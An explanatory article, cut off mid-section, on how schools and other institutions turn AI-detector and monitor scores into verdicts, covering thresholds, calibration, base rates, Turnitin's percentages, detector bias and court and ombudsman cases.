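# How institutions turn AI classifier scores into yes-or-no verdicts

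## The steps from a score to a verdict

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. Most classifiers take in an item, such as an essay, a video, a post or the log of an AI system at work, and compute a *score*. A higher score means the item more closely resembles what the program is built to find. A *detector* is a classifier built to identify AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio or video. A *monitor* is a classifier or AI model that checks another AI system's actions for misuse or misbehaviour. Schools, newsrooms, online platforms and AI companies use such scores to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a student cheated or whether a post stays up. There are several steps between the score and the decision, some in the software and some in the institution's own rules.

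*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a classroom case in which a biology undergraduate submits an essay so fluent and tidy that it looks suspicious. The instructor pastes it into a detector, which returns "98% AI-generated" within seconds. If the assignment prohibited AI help, that score can quickly lead to an accusation.

After a detector scores an essay, the process varies by university but usually goes as follows. Someone, usually the detector's maker, has already set a *threshold*, the score at or above which an item counts as positive. If the essay reaches it, the software produces a *flag*, before anyone at the university has decided anything. The instructor sees the *display*, which is a percentage or label. A *reviewer*, who may be the instructor or a panel, examines the flagged essay and any other available evidence, such as drafts, earlier work or an interview with the student.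 The university then gives its *verdict*, responsible or not responsible, and any penalty. If the student *appeals*, someone reviews the file again.

Real products complicate the order of these steps. The AI detector in Turnitin's plagiarism checker, for example, applies a threshold twice. It gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels those above a threshold as AI. Turnitin then shows the instructor the percentage of sentences labeled as AI. If that figure is between 1% and 19%, the instructor sees only an asterisk, because the company wants to avoid false alarms. A result of 98% would therefore mean that the detector labeled 98 of every 100 sentences it examined as AI. *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* (Spero, 2025) instead explains a 99% result from the detector company Pangram as confidence that AI wrote some portion of the text. Turnitin adds that it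 "does not make a determination of misconduct" and leaves that to the instructor.

An essay at Adelphi University in New York State went through every step. Orion Newby, a first-year student, submitted it for a history course in November 2024, and Turnitin scored it at 100%. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met with Newby, and filed a violation report that cited the score. In court papers that Newsday describes, Oelze wrote that the score alone was not "conclusive proof", but that the essay also seemed too advanced for a first-year student, strayed from the course's focus, and referred to works that were not on the reading list. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

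On December 3 the university's academic integrity officer wrote to Newby that Oelze had found him responsible, and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. Oelze had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. He emailed Newby that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer denied the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and found it sufficient. In January 2026 a New York trial court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026). If Oelze's email is accurate, the professor thought he was reporting a suspicion and the office treated his report as the finding, so it is hard to say who had weighed the evidence and reached a verdict before the appeal.

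### Counting the errors

The software's mistakes are the easiest to count. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 items, of which 100 are real targets, such as AI-written essays, and 900 are not. It flags 90 of the targets and 45 of the non-targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent items | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

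The *true-positive rate* is the share of real targets that the classifier flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent items that it flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real targets (90 out of 135, or 67%). The first two rates divide by a row total and precision divides by a column total, so a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate can be wrong about a third of the items it flags. By Bayes' theorem, precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all examined items that are real targets (here 10%).

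Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, can make a classifier look better than it is. The classifier in the table gets 945 out of 1,000 items right, or 94.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

People who work with these tools do mix up the rates. The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using the AI detection tool in Turnitin*, written for markers in 2023, reports Turnitin's false-positive rate of 1% and concludes that 1 in every 100 *claims* of AI use is likely to be false. But the 1% is a share of human-written documents, not of accusations. With a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier in the table flags 9 innocent items alongside its 90 targets, so 9 of its 99 flags, or one in eleven, are false. The guide also tells markers that the score alone is never sufficient evidence for a misconduct case, which limits the harm this mistake could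 do.

### All thresholds at once

The table describes the classifier at one threshold. With the same scores but a higher threshold, it might flag only 60 of the targets and 9 innocent items, giving a true-positive rate of 60%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a precision of 87%. Lowering the threshold instead might flag 98 targets and 180 innocent items, and the same three measures would be 98%, 20% and 35%.

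The *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. The table corresponds to the point with a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%. A threshold above every score gives the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing, and a threshold below every score gives the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent item, counting a tie as half. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

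Someone has to pick one point on the curve, and one common method starts from the false-positive rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 30,925 abstracts held out of its training, so about 1% of human-written abstracts score at or above it. The resulting threshold means little for any other detector. *IdeaLens* (2026) presents two versions of a detector for AI-generated ideas. One flags a text when its estimated probability of human authorship falls below 0.137 and the other when it falls below 0.087, although both thresholds target the same 1% false-positive rate.

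### When a score is a probability

A reader who sees 98% will probably take it as a 98% chance. That reading is right only if the score has *calibration*: of all items scored 80%, about 80% are real targets, and likewise at every other level. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) writes the condition as

$$f(X) \approx P(Y = 1 \mid f(X)),$$

where $f(X)$ is the score of item $X$, and $Y = 1$ means that the item is a real target.

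A good ROC curve does not guarantee calibration, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score from a calibrated detector turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 but keeps the order the same. Every old threshold therefore has an exact equivalent, and the ROC curve is identical, yet half of the items now scored 0.25 are real targets. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) describes the usual repairs, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both fit a correction that maps raw scores to observed frequencies without retraining the classifier.

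Recalibrating a classifier requires cases with known answers, preferably many of them and from the place where the institution will use it. A hospital often learns later whether a patient had the disease, but a university seldom learns for certain who wrote an essay. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not be calibrated in a classroom where AI essays are much rarer or much more common.

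The 67% precision in the table is an average over all 135 flagged items, from those that barely reached the threshold to those at the top of the scale. The instructor needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct for one particular essay, and a calibrated score comes closer to that because it gives the probability for items with the same score.

### What each step throws away

With a calibrated detector and a threshold of 0.50, essays scored 0.51 and 0.99 get the same flag, although the first is about as likely to be human-written as AI-written and the second is almost certainly AI-written. An essay scored 0.49 gets no flag, even though it hardly differs from the one scored 0.51. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls the habit of using 0.5 as the cutoff a convention without a clear principle behind it.

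*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, warns that sorting a continuous measurement into categories discards information, most of all when there are only two. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* gives an example from trials of exercise in pregnancy, where splitting women into two groups by body mass index lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data. The REMARK guideline accepts that decisions require categories, but an institution could wait to apply the cutoff until the end, after the reviewer has seen the score.

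Many detectors apply the threshold to each sentence before combining the results into a score for the whole document. If two 50-sentence essays on Turnitin each have 49 sentences over the threshold, the instructor sees 98% for both, even if those 49 sentences all score 0.99 in one essay and just above the threshold in the other.

The verdict can also lose the distinction between AI-written and AI-assisted text. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, estimates what fractions of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. *IdeaLens* converts these estimates to a yes or no by adding the AI-written fraction to half the AI-assisted fraction and counting the text as AI if the sum is at least 0.5. A text rated AI-assisted throughout scores exactly 0.5, so it gets the same verdict as one written entirely by AI. This matters where a university allows AI assistance but forbids AI-written text. *Why AI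 Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial detectors at a threshold of 0.50 on abstracts that an AI system had only lightly edited, as a stand-in for help that the rules permit. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of these abstracts.

Error rates can be misapplied in the same way, because a published rate applies to only one cutoff. GPTZero, another detector, labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and reports low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. The false-positive rate was very low for the "AI" label, but rose about tenfold when "Mixed" also counted as AI use and lower confidence was accepted. An admissions officer who treats every "Mixed" label as a positive can therefore expect a much higher false-positive rate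 than the one reported for the "AI" label.

The classifier's error rate is often missing by the time an institution reaches a verdict. The court's account of the Adelphi case mentions a score of 100%, a report, a finding and a denied appeal, but not how often Turnitin is wrong. This makes an appeal harder, because the student has little to argue against. *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), from the OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes such a case. Turnitin had indicated a high percentage of AI text, the student sat an oral examination, and a panel found misconduct. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint because the university had not shown what evidence led the panel to its finding on AI, which could have damaged the student's appeal.

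Review can put information back, however. In August and September 2026, two news outlets ran the published writing of Santiago Schnell, then provost of Dartmouth College, through AI detectors, and the results led to an inquiry. According to Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), the committee used no detector in reaching its findings. It read Schnell's logged exchanges with the AI model Claude and his correspondence, and compared them with the publishers' disclosure rules. It concluded that he had broken those rules at least twice, though it also complained that he had not handed over logs from his personal accounts. He resigned, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). The committee's findings rested on records that a reader could check without knowing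 anything about the detectors' error rates.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

Four kinds of institution turn scores into verdicts on a large scale. A school or university decides whether a student broke its rules on AI. A student wrongly found guilty can lose a grade or a career, while one whose violation is missed gets credit for work they did not do. An accusation can harm a student even if it is later dropped. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this is part of why she did not get one.

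A newsroom or fact-checking organisation decides whether a picture or recording is genuine, and a mistake either spreads a fake under a trusted name or discredits true evidence. A platform decides whether a post breaks its rules, and a mistake either silences somebody who did nothing wrong or leaves fraud or abuse in public view. An AI company decides whether to block a request to its model or stop something the model is doing, and a mistake can turn away a legitimate user, halt harmless work, or let a dangerous request or action through.

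## What the number on the screen measures

An instructor who reads "98% AI-generated" needs to know what the 98% measures, and Schnell lists several possibilities. It may be a probability, if the score is calibrated. It may be a share, such as the percentage of sentences that resemble AI writing. It may be a percentile, meaning the essay scored higher than 98% of some reference collection. If that collection holds only human essays, about 2 in 100 of them score at least as high. Or it may be the classifier's raw output, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1.

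A rescaled output is easy to mistake for a probability. Many classifiers first compute a number $z$ that can take any value, and then apply the logistic function

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which turns $z = 3.9$ into 0.98. If the developer had doubled every $z$, the same essay would score 0.9996, and with every $z$ halved it would score 0.88. At most one of these three scales can be calibrated.

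One product can involve two kinds of percentage. An older explanation of Turnitin's figure, on a University of Southern California help page, describes it as the amount of text that the model determined to be AI-generated "with 98% confidence". An instructor who saw 40% had to distinguish the share of text labeled AI-generated from the model's confidence in that label. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that Turnitin found educators were confused about how to interpret its scores.

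### How Turnitin builds its percentage

When Turnitin launched its detector in 2023, the software first cut each submission into segments of a few hundred words. The segments overlapped, according to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), so that the model scored each sentence together with its neighbours. In an example that the University of Liverpool reproduces, the software highlights values above 0.8. In October 2026 Turnitin changed the model to improve its accuracy where human and AI writing meet.

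The displayed percentage is the share of evaluated sentences that the model labels as AI. The software leaves out lists, headings, references, tables, formulas and code, so the evaluated sentences can make up much less than the whole document. Suppose a ten-page lab report is mostly tables and calculations, with 20 sentences of discussion, and the model labels 10 of those sentences as AI. The instructor sees 50%, although the 10 sentences fill less than a page.

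The figure also depends on when the student submits. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a list of updates, records changes in October 2025 and February 2026 that were meant to catch more AI text. Existing reports keep their scores unless someone resubmits the file. After the October update, the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned that a student's draft and final version might get different scores because of the change. In August 2026 Turnitin merged its categories for AI-generated text and AI-generated text reworded by a paraphrasing program, so new reports no longer show which of the two the software found.

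None of these steps estimates the chance that the student cheated. The percentage reflects how many sentences passed the threshold, not how far they passed it, so a result of 30% may come from one pasted section that the model scored as almost certainly AI. A high percentage can also look like stronger evidence than it is. The sentences of an essay usually share a writer and a subject, and the model scores each one together with the text around it. Whatever makes one sentence look like AI will probably affect the others, so the sentence labels are far from independent evidence.

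Turnitin says its detector's basic signal is word choice, because AI models tend to pick highly probable next words more consistently than people do. The company warns of false positives in text that repeats itself, varies little in structure, or paraphrases without developing new ideas, as many weak student essays do. In a document of only a few hundred words, the prediction is mostly "all or nothing", so an essay with some AI text may be labeled entirely AI-written. The model learned its patterns from examples, and Turnitin says it may not be possible to explain an individual result feature by feature, so an instructor can't always find out why an essay was flagged.

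### The error no detector can remove

Better software could avoid some of these mistakes, but it can't reduce them below a certain minimum. Schnell describes this limit with a standard statistical formula.

Suppose that every essay is either fully human or fully AI-written, that the two kinds are equally common, and that an ideal detector knows exactly how probable each possible text $x$ is under each source. Call these probabilities $P_H(x)$ for humans and $P_A(x)$ for AI. The detector's best policy is to name the source that makes the text more probable. It is then wrong whenever the text came from the other one. Adding up those errors over all texts gives the smallest possible average error:

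$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)\right].$$

TV is the total variation distance. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing that text. It is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose, for example, that essays come in only three styles. Humans write plain essays 10% of the time, average ones 30% and ornate ones 60%, while the AI writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The overlap is 10% + 30% + 10% = 50%, so TV is 0.5 and even the ideal detector gets a quarter of essays wrong. Moving the threshold only changes which essays it gets wrong.

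The formula does not give the size of the overlap for real essays, which can be small. A detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate can never exceed TV, so if a detector does very well on a fair test, the two kinds of text in that test must be far apart. More text also helps the ideal detector, or at least cannot hurt it. But Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language write differently, and a detector may easily separate one writer's text from AI text but barely separate another's.

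### One detector for many writers

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, turns that point into an argument about universities. A university usually has a single document from a student and does not know how that student normally writes. Let $p_\theta$ be the distribution of texts from student $\theta$, and $p_M$ the distribution from the AI. Then for any detector that looks only at the text,

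$$\text{false-positive rate for student } \theta \;\geq\; \text{true-positive rate} - \mathrm{TV}(p_\theta, p_M).$$

If a student's essays are nearly indistinguishable from AI essays, a detector that flags most AI essays must also flag most of that student's. In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 from AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must flag at least 75% of the honest essays from those students. Even if it flagged no one else, that would be 7.5% of all honest essays, or 750 in 10,000. If the university instead caps every student's false-positive rate at 1%, and the student closest to the AI is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

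The 750 "false accusations" Garland describes are flags, which a reviewer may still dismiss. Blaming the university's ignorance of each student's style is also problematic, because the inequality holds for every student separately. A university that knew exactly how a student wrote would face the same trade-off for that student. It could, however, use different rules for different students, and so go easier on those whose prose is close to the AI's.

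The inequality is sound, but the numbers are weak. Garland offers them as an illustration and says nobody has measured them. To defend the small distance of 0.05, Garland cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 between pooled human writing and the output of older GPT-3 models, and treats the pooled distance as an upper limit for the students closest to the AI. But Garland's own appendix says the pooled distance is at most the average of the individual distances, which makes it a lower limit on that average. The estimates therefore don't support a figure of 0.05, though they don't rule it out for some students.

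Garland's estimate of the share of students affected relies partly on the best-known experiment in this field. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on human-written essays, 91 of them for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

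Liang and colleagues traced much of the gap to *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to produce more predictable text, and so do AI models. The TOEFL essays looked more human to the detectors after the researchers had ChatGPT give them a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the average false-positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose from 5% to 57%.

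These results are from 2023. The samples were small, the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Purpose-built detectors have done much better. Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which makes the GRE, a graduate admissions test, trained detectors on 10,000 essays by test-takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

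The two findings are compatible, because the second team had advantages that a university lacks. Hao explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) that a standardized test has fixed questions, supervised conditions and a large stock of authentic answers to train on. Hao, a co-author of the ETS study, thinks people overreacted to Liang's small dataset, but also reports that such detectors quickly go out of date. Those trained on essays from earlier GPT models generally struggled with essays from GPT-5, although training on essays from all the models together solved this. Hao knows of no generally reliable method for detecting essays that a person and an AI wrote together.

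So the 61% measures what seven early detectors could not tell apart, and is a poor guide to what no detector could tell apart. Turnitin's published error rates allow a rough check. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* reports that, in the company's own tests, the detector caught 84.2% of AI documents and flagged 0.7% of human ones. If 10% of writers were within 0.05 of AI text, Garland's inequality would require a false-positive rate of at least 7.9%. At 0.7%, fewer than one writer in a hundred can be that close. However, Turnitin tested archived papers that may not resemble the assignments in a particular course, and Garland notes that a narrow task, such as summarizing an article in 500 words, brings human and AI texts closer together. The check does not undermine Garland's practical advice that, before using a detector, a university should run it on essays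 known to be human, separately for each group of students and type of task.

### What a high score responds to

A detector that almost never flags untouched human prose may still not measure what a university cares about. Karr and colleagues collected 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They then used the AI model Gemini 3 Flash to produce three more versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone (the "light" edit), a rewrite that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract written from the article. Pangram and GPTZero scored every version. The table gives the share that each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.50.

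| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewrite of the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewrite using the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

In the first and last rows for 2013–2015, Pangram flagged 97.4% of the fully AI-written abstracts and none of the 306 originals, so it separated the two kinds of text almost completely in this sample.

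The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of recent originals in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues see this gap as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, and note that scores rise with the proportion of long words and academic vocabulary. But neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–2015. Unless theologians' prose has changed a great deal for some other reason, differences in AI use probably explain much of the gap.

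Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cleared few of the rewritten abstracts, because few texts scored in between. On the 2023–2025 set, Pangram's flag rate for rewrites of the abstract alone fell from 85.1% to 79.8%, and GPTZero's from 49.4% to 48.2%. For originals, Pangram's rate fell from 15.8% to 14.9% and GPTZero's from 10.1% to 8.6%. An instructor can't tell from a Pangram score of 1.000, the maximum, whether Gemini rewrote an abstract or wrote it from scratch. At least a quarter of the recent abstracts it had only rewritten got that score, as did at least three-quarters of those it had written from scratch.

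Low scores are no more reliable as evidence of honest work. Karr and colleagues ran all the versions through Undetectable AI, a program that rewords text to get it past detectors. Each of the two detectors then missed at least 96% of the AI-made versions.

The study counts every original as human and every Gemini version as AI, even though AI may have helped write some of the recent originals. Its light edit goes well beyond correcting grammar, since the prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something. The researchers tested only published abstracts in English, with one rewriting model and one evasion program, so the results may not apply to student essays. They conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion does, but they measured only how often text was flagged. Their finding that polishing raises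 scores fits other evidence. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment on letters to a medical journal, in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them.

### From AI wording to a broken rule

Schnell separates three inferences that lead from a score to a verdict: the text resembles AI writing, so an AI produced it; an AI produced it, so this student used one; and this student used one, so the student broke the rules. Each inference needs its own evidence. A detector can help with the first and perhaps the second, but its score cannot show who typed the prompt or what the assignment allowed.

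Whether a high score indicates a violation depends on the rules of the course. Suppose a student writes a complete draft and has an AI model improve the English, and the result scores 98%. The student has broken the rules if the course bans all AI but not if it permits language editing, even though the score may be correct in indicating that an AI chose many of the words. The University of Liverpool tells markers that some assignments require AI use and that they can ignore the score there, provided the student has cited the AI text properly. It also says that in its own tests, Turnitin picked up text from the writing assistant Grammarly, which some students use as a "reasonable adjustment" for a disability. Turnitin says that its detector does not flag Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections in most cases, but probably will flag text from Grammarly's generative features. A marker therefore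 needs to know which features the student used and which ones the university had approved.

A low score doesn't rule out misconduct either. A student who takes the whole argument from an AI model but writes every sentence personally may score close to zero, and so may one who pays another person to write the essay. Both could be guilty of serious misconduct under rules that require independent work, even though a detector that reported human wording would be correct.

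## Why the same flag means more in one place than in another

The probability that an AI wrote a flagged essay, whether or not the course rules allowed it, depends on both the detector and how common AI essays are among those it checks. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to combine the two.

Write $T$ for a real target, $I$ for an innocent item and $F$ for a flag. By the theorem,

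$$P(T \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(F)} \quad\text{and}\quad P(I \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(F)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(F)$, the share of all items that the classifier flags:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(I \mid F)}}_{\text{odds after}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(T)}{P(I)}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid I)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}.$$

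The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a flag is for a real target than for an innocent item, or the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. If those rates are 90% and 5%, the ratio is 18. At a base rate of 10%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 18 gives the odds after the flag, which are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. That is a probability of two in three, the same 67% precision found earlier by counting.

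Schnell works through the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones (in medical terms, 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity). An AI essay is therefore 19 times as likely to be flagged as a human one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so 16% of its 590 flags are correct. If half of the essays are AI-written, it flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. The table adds two base rates between 1% and 50%, and shows what share of the unflagged essays are AI-written.

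| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Precision | AI share of unflagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 19 to 99 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 5% |

The same correction applies to a calibrated score. Suppose a detector was calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI essays, so a score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 that an essay is AI-written. In a course where 10% of essays are AI-written, the same score means odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. Where 1% are AI-written, it means odds of 49 to 99, or 33%. These figures assume that the essays in the course otherwise resemble the ones used for calibration.

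An instructor who runs only suspicious essays through the detector starts from higher odds. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes this point about medicine, where a patient with a distinctive rash and a fever is much more likely to have the disease than someone picked at random. But the likelihood ratio has to come from the same group as the odds. If the instructor picks out essays for their smooth, predictable prose, and the detector responds to the same trait, honest essays in that pile will be falsely flagged more often than honest essays in general, and a ratio of 19 will be too high.

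If a second detector's errors were independent of the first's, a second flag would multiply the odds by 19 again, raising the probability from 16% to 78% at a base rate of 1%. If the two detectors always agreed, the second flag would add nothing. Real detectors fall somewhere in between. For example, all seven that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 essays.

### How people judge a positive result

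The arithmetic is short, but psychologists have found for half a century that people often get it wrong. *Base-rate neglect* is judging what a flag or other evidence means without considering how rare its target is. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, a report from the early 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky argued that people predict by resemblance. When people guess someone's profession from a personality sketch, they consider how well the sketch fits the stereotype of a profession and pay little attention to how many people are in that profession.

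The best-known test involves a taxicab. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe, a cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was Blue are

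$$\frac{15}{85} \times \frac{80}{20} = \frac{12}{17},$$

which is a probability of 41%, so the cab was more likely Green. The typical answer is 80%. That would be correct in a city with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, so someone who ignores the base rate is in effect assuming one of 50%.

Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem, with the colours swapped, mainly to applicants to the Hebrew University during their entrance exams, when they had good reason to try hard. In Bar-Hillel (1977), *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, 36% of them answered exactly 80% and only about 10% came near 41%. The pattern held when the base rate, the witness's reliability or the order of the facts changed. Bar-Hillel argues that people leave the base rate out because they think it is irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Lyon and Slovic, participants chose between written arguments that only the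 base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness alone. Hammerton left the base rate out of a similar problem, and participants showed no sign of noticing that they needed it. An instructor looking at a detector's percentage usually isn't given the base rate either.

People can use base rates, however. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the witness from the story, almost everyone correctly answered 15%. In another version, the two companies were the same size, but Green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents. The correct answer was still 41%, and the median response fell to 60%. Tversky and Kahneman think this is because the accident figures suggest a cause, such as reckless Green drivers, whereas the number of cabs on the road suggests nothing about any particular cab. If they are right, people may easily set aside a figure like "1% of essays here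 are AI-written", since it gives no reason why a particular student would be honest.

Doctors interpret test results for a living, and they make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman report a 1978 study in which Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false-positive rate. The participants had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Of 1,000 people, one is sick and about 50 of the healthy ones test positive, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Almost half of the participants said 95%, and 11 of the 60 said 2%. A 2014 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Greenspun (2015) quotes, reported similar results, with 27 of 61 respondents answering 95% and 14 answering correctly.

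The Harvard question didn't say how often the test catches the disease. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) used a version that said the test catches every case. The median answer from 553 American primary-care practitioners was still 95%.

Morgan and colleagues also asked practitioners about realistic patients and found a different mistake, which was overestimating the chance of disease before the test. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors for breast cancer, the median estimate was 5% before a mammogram, when the true figure is 0.2% to 0.3%, and 50% after a positive result, when the evidence supports 3% to 9%. For a urine culture, the researchers calculated the likelihood ratio implied by the practitioners' estimates before and after the test. The median was 9, which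 matches the evidence, but the estimates after the test were still far too high because the practitioners put the chance of infection beforehand at 20% when it was 1% at most. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found the same kind of overestimate, with a median of 10% for breast cancer before testing against a true 0.2%.

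An instructor who overestimates how many students cheat can therefore respond sensibly to a flag and still reach the wrong conclusion. Telling instructors to remember the base rate of cheating won't fix this unless somebody finds out what that rate is.

Researchers disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank wrote that the central question had become when and why people neglect base rates, rather than whether they do. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, went further and argued that psychologists had been "oversold on the base rate fallacy". He concluded from the literature that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that how much depends on how the task is structured and how it presents the numbers. One reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the critique persuasive but possibly overstated. It defended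 laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' theorem as the standard for judging answers.

Later experiments mostly support the view that the task matters. *The environmental malleability of base-rate neglect* (Turpin, Meyers and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which 799 people readily used base rates once the competing stereotype had little causal connection to the question. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) notes that nearly all the evidence for neglect comes from problems with very rare targets, high true-positive rates and low false-positive rates. That is a good reason to doubt that neglect is a general law of human reasoning, but many people who use detectors and monitors face just these conditions, with a rare target and an apparently excellent test. None of these experiments tested instructors or moderators,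 so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to them. Giving counts, such as "95 of 590 flagged essays", instead of percentages seems to help.

### When the target is very rare

When the target is rare enough, almost all flags are false, and even careful reasoning can't make one reliable. In 2017, police in Cardiff used face recognition to search the crowds around a football final for people on a watchlist. According to Scientific American, the software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470, of whom 2,297 were false matches. It wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd, but its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 7%.

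Computer security researchers met this problem early. An intrusion detection system reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and perhaps two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in about 10 records, so about 20 of the million records show a real intrusion. That is a base rate of 0.002%, or odds of about 1 to 50,000 before any alarm.

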